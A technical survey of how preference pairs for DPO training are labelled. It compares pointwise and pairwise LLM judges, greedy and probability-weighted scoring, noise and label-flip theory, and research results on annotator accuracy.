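# How the method of labelling preferences affects models trained with DPO

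## How preference pairs for DPO are labelled

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where one response in each pair is labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate model of human preferences and then train the language model against it. DPO skips the first step and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

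Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training of a chat model after pretraining into three parts: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the format of question and answer; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF and related methods; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He describes preference fine-tuning as largely about style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. These qualities have no answer key, so the training depends heavily on who or what labels the pairs. People used to label them, but now another language model often does. Developers have to decide whether to show that model one response at a time or two together, and whether to ask it for a score or just a verdict. It is not obvious in advance that these choices matter much to the trained model.

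### From prompts to pairs

The usual pipeline has five steps.

1. Collect prompts (many papers call them instructions).
2. Sample several responses to each prompt. A response from the model in training is on-policy; a response from any other model is off-policy.
3. Have an annotator judge the responses. The annotator may be a person or a model.
4. Form pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response.
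5. Train the model on the pairs with the DPO loss.

In the original outline by Rafailov and colleagues, the starting model generates two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses between them. Later datasets include four or more responses per prompt, which gives several possible pairs, so someone has to decide which pairs to keep.

### What the training loss uses

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality, the reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

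$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two responses to the same prompt, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their hidden rewards, and $a \succ b$ means that the annotator prefers $a$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the annotator prefers each response half the time. If they differ by 1, the annotator prefers the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

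RLHF looks for a model that earns high reward without drifting far from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training. That problem has a known solution. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the new model's probability for the same response, and write $\rho(y)$ for the second divided by the first. For the best model this ratio is

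$$\rho(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of the response, $\beta$ sets how strongly the training penalises drift, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. So $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

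$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability it gives to a response $y$ divided by the reference model's probability for the same response. Each pair in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ has a winning (chosen) response $y_w$ and a losing (rejected) response $y_l$, and the loss is averaged over these pairs. Minimising the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference model.

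In this formula, the annotator only determines which response is labelled $w$ and which $l$. The formula has no term for the margin, the difference between the two scores. At the first training step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, whether the annotator gave the two responses 9 and 0 or 6 and 5. Later in training, a pair has more weight in the gradient when the model ranks its two responses wrongly, but that weight is calculated from the model's own probabilities and doesn't include the annotator's margin.

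*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores, using a loss that included a margin $m$, the rescaled difference between the two responses' scores. The loss was $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m)$, so the model had to separate a clear win by more than a narrow one. Standard DPO has no such margin, although some variants include a similar offset.

If the prompts and responses are fixed, a labelling method can affect a DPO-trained model only by changing which response is preferred in some pairs or which pairs are included in the dataset. Two annotators who prefer the same response in every pair, and whose scores lead the developer to keep the same pairs, produce identical training data even if their scores differ.

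### Annotators and their prompts

Traditionally, a person labels a preference pair by reading two responses and picking one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected such choices through Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Visitors learn which models wrote the replies only after voting. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

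A classifier reward model is a language model with an extra linear layer on top, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of text. Developers train it on preference pairs already labelled by one of the methods described here, using the loss $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $r_\phi$ is the model's output. DPO's loss is also based on the Bradley-Terry model, but has a ratio of probabilities in place of the explicit reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call such reward models discriminative and add that developers can also fit them to absolute ratings by regression. After Bradley-Terry training, an output of 3.1 means little until it is compared with the output for another response to the same prompt, because the loss constrains only the differences between outputs.

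A generative judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to write a score or verdict. Any format is possible, but three are common.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response without the competing ones. With the very short prompt in *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judge evaluates by "directly scoring the overall quality of the response from 0 to 9". With the prompt from Zheng and colleagues, the judge first gives a brief explanation and then has to "rate the response on a scale of 1 to 10". The developer then forms pairs by comparing the scores.

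In pairwise scoring, the prompt contains two responses and the judge scores each. The corresponding prompt from He and colleagues describes the job as "comparing two responses to the same query" and requires two lines of output, one with a score for A and one with a score for B. The two scores are not independent because, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the judge scores the first response before the second, and what it has already written affects what it writes next.

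In pairwise choice, the judge picks the better response without scoring either one. Zheng and colleagues instruct it to "choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions" and answers the question better, and to end with the letter A or B, or C for a tie. Wang and colleagues, who call this format pairwise ranking, also tried a five-step scale with separate symbols for "significantly better" and "slightly better". This scale gives a rough measure of how much better one response is, which standard DPO does not use.

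In both pairwise formats, the verdict can depend on which response comes first, a problem that pointwise scoring avoids. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then had GPT-4 compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 returned a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. This was a harsh test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart, but it explains why the usual precaution is to run every comparison in both orders. The developer can then average the two results, or count a win only if the same response wins in both orders and call everything else a tie.

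*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses "pointwise" and "pairwise" to describe training losses rather than methods of labelling. Its pairwise losses depend on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, while its pointwise losses push the chosen one up and the rejected one down separately. DPO is pairwise in this sense, even when the labels come from pointwise scoring.

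### Three ways to read a score

When a generative judge is about to output a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each digit. $P_k$ is the probability of score $k$ on a scale from 0 to 9, rescaled so that the ten probabilities sum to 1. A developer can turn these probabilities into a single number in three ways.

The greedy score is the most likely digit:

$$S_{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_k P_k$$

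The sampled average is the mean of $N$ scores from separate runs with randomness switched on. He and colleagues used five runs at temperature 1.0, the setting at which the judge draws each digit with exactly its own probability:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

The probability-weighted score needs one run and no sampling, but it does require access to the probabilities themselves, which not every commercial provider exposes:

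$$S_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,P_k$$

Suppose the judge gives response A the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the scores 6, 7 and 8, and gives response B 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the scores 5, 6 and 7. Both have a greedy score of 7, so they tie. Their probability-weighted scores are 7.3 and 6.5, so A is preferred. The sampled average is a noisy estimate of the probability-weighted score. With five runs per response, the difference between the averages has an expected value of 0.8 and a standard error of about 0.4, so the averages will occasionally tie or favour B.

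Ties of this kind are common with greedy scores. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B judge a standard set of response pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation. Greedy scores tied in 17% of cases with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also found that writing an explanation before the score concentrates the probabilities around one value. The greedy and probability-weighted scores are then close, so the choice between them matters less.

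### One prompt, four responses

For example, a pointwise judge using greedy decoding might score four responses to one prompt, A to D, at 8, 6, 6 and 3. The four responses form six possible pairs.

| Pair | Scores | Margin | What goes into the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8, 6 | 2 | A chosen, B rejected |
| A and C | 8, 6 | 2 | A chosen, C rejected |
| A and D | 8, 3 | 5 | A chosen, D rejected |
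| B and C | 6, 6 | 0 | nothing: a tie has no winner |
| B and D | 6, 3 | 3 | B chosen, D rejected |
| C and D | 6, 3 | 3 | C chosen, D rejected |

This produces five training pairs, and the loss treats the pair with margin 5 exactly like the pairs with margin 2. If the developer instead reads the same judge's output as probability-weighted scores, the scores might be 8.1, 6.3, 5.9 and 3.2. No winner changes, but B and C no longer tie, so they form a sixth pair with a margin of 0.4. It is hard to tell from the scores whether such a pair reflects a real preference or just noise. Many developers also filter pairs at this stage, for instance by keeping only the best response against the worst, or only pairs within some range of margins. These filters all use the scores, so the way the developer reads the judge's output affects which pairs are kept.

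The formats also differ in how much computation they need. For $k$ responses, pointwise scoring takes $k$ judge calls. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so comparing all of them in both orders takes $k(k-1)$ calls. With four responses that is 4 calls against 12, and with eight it is 8 against 56. Zheng and colleagues mention this quadratic growth as a drawback of pairwise comparison. Each pairwise prompt also holds two responses, so for $k = 4$ the judge processes 24 responses' worth of text instead of 4. A developer who wants only one pair per prompt needs just two pairwise calls. Averaging five runs per response raises the number of pointwise calls for four responses from 4 to 20, which narrows or reverses the difference.

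### From human choices to AI scores

People labelled the larger early preference datasets. Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons contain about 118,000 pairs and OpenAI's summarisation data about 93,000. Cui and colleagues argued that time, money and the limits of annotators' knowledge had kept such datasets either small or narrow, and that this held back researchers outside the large companies most. In response, they built UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled entirely by GPT-4.

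UltraFeedback takes 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 wrote one response each, giving about 256,000 responses in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score and giving a short rationale.

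UltraFeedback contains both comparative and pointwise scores, though people often describe it as a dataset of individual ratings. For the four aspect scores, Cui and colleagues put all four responses into one prompt so that GPT-4 would apply the same standard to each. These scores are therefore comparative, much like pairwise scores but with four responses at once. For the overall score from 1 to 10, which GPT-4 gave along with a written critique, they put each response in its own prompt, so this score is pointwise.

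Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the aspect scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same human data to both. On three sets of human preferences, the two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the aspect-score model reached 65.2% and the overall-score model 62.0%. The researchers suggested that four separate aspect scores may be more precise than one overall score, or that GPT-4 may have scored more consistently because it saw all four responses together. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both conditions changed at once. It also measured the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of models trained with DPO.

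Others have adapted UltraFeedback's general plan, which is to collect responses to many prompts from a pool of models and have a strong model annotate them. He et al. kept the pool at 17 models but chose newer open ones, and replaced GPT-4 with open-weight judges that score from 0 to 9. They also cite Magpie-DPO, a dataset that pairs on-policy responses with labels from a classifier reward model. Because published recipes differ in annotator, format and scoring at once, comparing the finished models is a poor way to measure the effect of any one choice.

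### The benchmarks

Some tests of labelling measure how often the annotator picks the response that people marked as better, and others measure downstream performance, meaning how well the model trained on the labels does. RewardBench tests annotators, and nearly everything else in the table measures trained models. MT-Bench can do both, because it is a set of questions for chat models that also comes with human votes on pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues use those votes to test judges.

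| Benchmark | Contents | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts in the version of Wang and colleagues, each with a chosen and a rejected response | Fixed labels; no language model |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects | A language model gives a score from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from real users | A language model compares each answer with a baseline model's |
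| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general instructions | A language model compares each answer with a baseline model's; the win rate includes a correction for length |
| WildBench | 1,024 hard queries from real conversations | A language model scores each answer with the help of a checklist |
| LiveBench | Questions from recent material, with regular replacements | Fixed correct answers; no language model |
| IFEval | Instructions with mechanically checkable demands, such as a minimum word count | A computer program |
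| InFoBench | Instructions broken down into separate yes-or-no requirements | A language model checks each requirement |
| FollowBench | Instructions that gain one constraint at a time | Rules for some tasks, a language model for the others |

Six of the nine benchmarks therefore depend on a language model for some or all of their grades, and those graders use the same formats as the annotators. MT-Bench normally scores answers pointwise, while Arena-Hard compares them in pairs. Arena-Hard's prompt, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), instructs the judge to start by "generating your own answer to the prompt" and then to compare both assistants' answers with it. If the annotator and the grader share a preference, such as for long answers, a model trained on that annotator's labels can score well partly by catering to it. AlpacaEval corrects for length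 for this reason. LiveBench and IFEval are much less exposed to the problem, but they cover tasks with checkable answers, and preference training is mostly aimed at tasks without them.

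## What theory says about scoring and comparing

Most of the theory relevant to labelling is about how often a method picks the better response in a pair, and how its mistakes affect DPO training.

### A noise model

Suppose response A is better than response B by a true gap $\Delta$. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each response its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $s$. The developer then subtracts one score from the other. Variances of independent errors add up, so the difference has an error of $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} = s\sqrt{2}$. In a direct comparison, the judge estimates the gap itself, with a single error of standard deviation $c$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of a correct label are

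$$P_{\text{score}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{compare}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{c}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Scoring is right more often only if $s < c/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71c$. A single score therefore has to be about 30% less noisy than a comparison just to break even.

| True gap | Scoring, $s = 1$ | Scoring, $s = 0.5$ | Comparing, $c = 1$ |
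|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The size of one method's advantage over the other depends on the gap in quality between the two responses, although the break-even point is the same for every gap. Both methods do little better than chance when the responses are nearly equal, and both are nearly always right when one response is far better, so the advantage is small in both cases.

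The model assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which probably makes a pointwise judge look less accurate than it is. If the judge is lenient on a certain prompt, it will overrate both responses, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared error. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two errors, the difference has an error of $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, so at $\rho = 0.5$ scoring is as accurate as comparing when $s = c$.

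The version with normal errors is Thurstone's 1927 model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the same setup gives the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between the errors is logistic instead. The two curves are similar, and the choice between them matters little here.

### Evidence from human annotators

Two scores can be converted into a comparison, so scores seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of seven tasks, 100 workers either answered with numbers or said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*,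 the follow-up by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), gives revised figures for the same tasks.

| Task | 2014: comparing | 2014: scoring | 2015: comparing | 2015: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
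| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Comparing was also faster in every task. But the revision weakens the result. The largest difference, for distances, shrinks from 29 points to 3, and scoring now does slightly better on taglines. Taglines and search results are the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers, but they had no correct answers, so "error" there means only that workers disagreed with each other. A bias that all of them shared would not show up.

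If all pairs in a task had the same gap and the errors were independent, the revised error rates for distances (17% for comparing and 20% for scoring) would imply $s \approx 0.8c$ under the noise model. A single distance estimate would then be less noisy than a comparison, and scoring would be less accurate only because it needs two estimates. For circles, the same calculation gives $s \approx 1.15c$.

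Shah and colleagues also asked which method estimates the underlying qualities better when a developer collects many judgments. They proved that for $d$ items and $n$ judgments, the smallest achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to $d/n$ with either method. Which method is better therefore depends on the two noise levels and the range of the qualities, and collecting more data doesn't change the answer. The proof is little help in locating the threshold, since the upper and lower bounds for comparisons in the 2014 version differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

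In three tasks, the researchers combined the answers of five workers per method. For spelling, scores gave slightly more accurate estimates of the true numbers than comparisons did (a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358). But comparisons gave a better ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.277 against 0.129, as they did in the other two tasks, and ranking is what matters for DPO labels. This evidence all comes from people, and a language model's errors could have a quite different pattern. For instance, its comparisons can depend on the order of the responses, which this noise model leaves out.

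### What averaging can repair

The mean of $N$ independent scores has a random error of $s/\sqrt{N}$, so averaged scores are more accurate than one comparison when $N > 2s^2/c^2$. If $s = c$, two scores per response are only as accurate as one comparison. With five scores per response, a gap of 1 and $s = c = 1$, averaging gives the right label 94% of the time, against 84% for one comparison. This takes ten judge calls, whereas a comparison takes one, or two if the developer runs it in both orders.

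Averaging does not remove a bias that is the same in every run. Suppose A is a short answer with a true quality of 7, B is a long one with a true quality of 6.5, and the judge adds a point for length. B's expected score is then 7.5. With $s = 1$, a single score per response gives the correct label 36% of the time. Averaging five runs lowers this to 21%, and averaging 25 lowers it to 4%. Accuracy falls because random errors are sometimes large enough to offset the bias, and averaging makes those errors smaller.

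The probability-weighted score has no sampling noise, so any remaining error comes from the judge's probabilities. Averaging over different judges can reduce this error, but only to the extent that their biases differ. In pairwise formats, showing the judge each pair in both orders can cancel a preference for the first position, but it does not affect a preference for length.

Averaging can also change the winner when there is no bias. Suppose a judge gives A a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and a score of 3 with probability 0.4, perhaps because it marks a step in the answer as wrong in only some runs. It always gives B a 6. A wins under greedy decoding, which gives it a 7, but B wins on the mean, because A's mean is $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 3 = 5.4$. If scores are averaged over five runs, B wins about two times in three, because A needs at least four 7s to average above 6.

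A is more likely to be the better response, but B has the higher expected score, so either choice is defensible. Preferring B for its higher mean assumes that the judge's scale has even steps. If a 3 on that scale stood for a quality of 5, A's mean would be 6.2, higher than B's. The mode doesn't depend on the spacing, but it ignores the 40% chance that A is bad. Whether the mean or the mode agrees more often with human labels has to be tested by experiment.

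### What wrong labels do to DPO

Imagine many similar pairs in which one response is clearly better, and an annotator who mislabels a fraction $e$ of them at random. Let $u$ be the implicit reward gap, $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ of the better response minus $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ of the worse one. The average DPO loss on these pairs is

$$L(u) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(u) - e\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u) - (1-e)$, which is zero at

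$$u^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 10% of labels wrong, the best gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. With 30% wrong it is $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, and with 50% it is zero, so the model learns nothing from the pairs. With no wrong labels there is no finite optimum, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

Random flips thus weaken the training signal without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. They also make it harder to learn from limited data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects the DPO loss for a known flip rate $e$ and proves, for a simplified class of models, that the trained model's error is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The first factor is 1.25 at 10% flips and 2.5 at 30%, so keeping the bound the same as with no flips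 would take about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% and 6.25 times as many at 30%.

DPO can learn the opposite of what people prefer if annotators make more errors in one direction than the other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that, in general, the optimal gap is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the recorded label favours A. This holds even when the flip rates differ between the two directions. Suppose people prefer the short response A in 60% of cases, and the annotator wrongly records B as preferred in 30% of those cases, but makes no errors when people prefer B. Then $q = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, the optimal gap is about $-0.32$, and DPO teaches the model to prefer B.

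Four papers flip preference labels on purpose and train models on the result with standard DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares each model with one trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no damage. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares each model with the model before preference training, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares each with Google's PaLM 2-L. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead measures how often the implicit reward of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, ranks pairs correctly. It is also the only one of the four whose flips depend on response length.

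| Experiment | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, win rate | 50 | 45.9 | | 34.5 | |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, win rate | 85.4 | | 80.4 | | 69.8 |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, win rate | | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | |
| *Learning Where It Matters*, accuracy with random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
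| *Learning Where It Matters*, accuracy with length-dependent flips | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

When random flips increase from 10% to 30%, performance falls by 11 points in the first row and only 3 in the third. The choice of opponent may explain part of this difference. A model that beats a fixed opponent 80% of the time can get noticeably worse and still win most comparisons, whereas comparing it with the same model trained on clean labels reveals small differences.

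The last two rows matter more for choosing an annotator. Random label flips at a rate of 10% lower accuracy by one point, while length-dependent flips at the same rate lower it by almost twelve, to near chance. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one small model on one dataset and the accuracies don't fall steadily, but the direction fits the theory. An annotator's total error rate is a poor guide to how much the errors will harm the model unless one also knows whether they follow a pattern.

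Modelling ordinary noise as uniform random flips also overstates its harm. In the noise model, mistakes cluster on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response matters little. Sun and colleagues make the same assumption and work out its effect for two responses from the same model. They assume that the true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the annotator is right with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $k$ measures the annotator's ability. The share of correct labels then depends only on the product $k\tau$. It is about 67% when $k\tau = 1$ and 78% when $k\tau = 2$. Doubling the annotator's ability therefore improves the labels as much as doubling the spread of the responses' rewards.

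### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the size of rewards right. They call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward $r$ does:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

$\hat r$ ranks responses in the same order as $r$ exactly when $\hat r$ is a strictly increasing function of $r$. For example, if three responses get rewards of 1, 2 and 50 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the best response is the same, and so are the labels on DPO pairs, provided the developer doesn't filter by margin.

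Since nobody observes the true reward, the researchers train the reward model to agree with noisy annotators, and prove that a model that agrees with them closely ranks responses mostly in the correct order. The proof assumes that annotators are right at least half the time, however small the gap in true reward between two responses, and more often as the gap grows. A strong length bias can break this assumption by making annotators wrong most of the time on some kinds of pairs.

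It is less clear that ranking responses is enough in reinforcement learning, where many methods use the size of the reward directly. *GOPO* (2026) points out a mismatch between fitting reward models to comparisons and then treating their outputs as meaningful quantities, and it proposes using only the ranks. This mismatch doesn't arise in DPO's labels, but losing the information about how much better one response is than another causes a separate problem when a model has to get worse on some prompts to get better on others.

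### The case for measuring strength

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training algorithm that sees only comparisons between responses can always find the best model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. For example, model 1 might give the better response to a medical question, and model 2 the better response to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Their comparison datasets are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

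The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Under these standard axioms from decision theory, the value of a model is the sum of the values of its responses across prompts. The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, not disagreement between annotators. It shows that comparisons can't always identify the best model, but not how often they fail in practice. It also requires a trade-off between prompts, because if one available model were best on every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that such trade-offs happen. In one DPO run, 27% of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than at the start.

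Bradley-Terry infers the strength of a preference from how often one response beats another, but win rates can fail to show how large an improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum argue that fixing an obvious spelling error and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly 100% of the time. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, so there is no win rate to observe. Asking a judge model with greedy decoding to repeat the comparison doesn't help, because it returns the same verdict each time.

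To measure strength directly, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The payments were hypothetical. Giving a price took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing, and on a small shared set the annotators agreed about 67% of the time. The researchers then replaced the DPO loss with a squared error that pulls the implicit reward gap towards the stated price $w$:

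$$\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) - w\big)^2$$

This method is called cardinal DPO (CDPO). In a small test with two models that differed on only three prompts, annotators could say directly which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In a simulation where a reward model supplied the labels, CDPO used the margin and DPO used only its sign. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward.

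The test closest to normal practice was less decisive. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human prices, and CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard against 3.8% for DPO. That is roughly 30 wins against 19 on 500 prompts, so the difference could easily be partly chance. On held-out pairs, the two methods ranked the preferred response higher about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). CDPO did better when the researchers weighted pairs by price (56.7% against 52.8%), as one would expect if it concentrates on important cases.

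The comparison is also hard to interpret because CDPO differs from DPO in its loss function as well as its data, and the researchers did not report a run with the squared loss and the same target for every pair. At a lower setting of $\beta$, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, without any weighting. Better priorities alone wouldn't explain this kind of gain, so some of the advantage may come from the loss.

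### Scores that become pairs

Whitfill and Slocum's argument supports keeping the strength of a preference in the training loss, whichever format produced it. It doesn't support collecting pointwise scores and reducing them to pairs before training, because that leaves the kind of dataset that the theorem covers. Their annotators saw both responses and put a price on the difference, which is closer to pairwise scoring than to pointwise scoring. Whitfill and Slocum also reject ordinary rating scales for their purpose, because a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1.

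One way to preserve the strength of a preference is to weight each pair's loss by it. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small classifier reward models on a fraction of a human-labelled dataset and used them to label the rest. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by $2\sigma(m) - 1$, where $m$ is the margin between the two responses' scores. A pair with a margin of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.20, and a pair with a margin of 5 gets 0.99. With human labels for 20% of the data, this method beat standard DPO with human labels for all of it, as judged by a separate reward model, though the results come from single training runs.

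Other researchers estimate preference strength from different information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits reward models to graded verdicts such as "slightly better", and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to decide. These signals don't always measure the same thing. A classifier trained on comparisons gives a large margin when it assigns a high probability to people choosing one response over the other, and that probability can be as high when the other response contains a spelling mistake as when it contains dangerous medical advice. Weighting DPO by that margin reduces the influence of doubtful labels, but the margin doesn't measure how much each improvement matters.

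## Tests of the annotators themselves

The easiest way to compare labelling methods is to test them on pairs where people have already decided which response is better. This requires no model training, so researchers can test many combinations of judge, format and scoring. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three much smaller judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging. Each judge used pointwise scoring, pairwise scoring and pairwise choice, with and without a written explanation. The pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench. For MT-Bench, the researchers measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs with unanimous human votes. Picking the right response earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

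### Greedy scores and ties

The probability-weighted score was more accurate than the greedy score in 92 of 120 cases. Each case is one judge using one format on one set of pairs, with or without an explanation. Pairwise choice has no scores, so for that format the researchers weighted the possible verdicts by their probabilities. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench without explanations.

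| Judge | Pointwise, greedy | Pointwise, weighted | Pairwise scoring, greedy | Pairwise scoring, weighted | Pairwise choice, greedy | Pairwise choice, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

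GPT-4o does best with pairwise choice, which beats pointwise scoring by 5.7 points with greedy decoding but by only 2.5 points with weighting. More than half of the apparent advantage of comparing therefore comes from using greedy decoding to read the scores. For the three small judges, pairwise scoring does better with greedy decoding and pointwise scoring does better with weighting, though only narrowly for Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, however, Mistral-7B reached 80.4% with weighted pairwise scoring and 74.0% with weighted pointwise scoring.

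Greedy pointwise scores are less accurate than weighted ones mainly because they produce ties (on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B). On those tied pairs, the weighted score picked the right response 72% and 69% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking the ties this way should add about $0.17 \times (72 - 50) \approx 3.7$ points for GPT-4o and $0.35 \times (69 - 50) \approx 6.7$ points for Llama. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1. On the pairs that didn't tie, the accuracy of the two methods differed by no more than 0.2 points.

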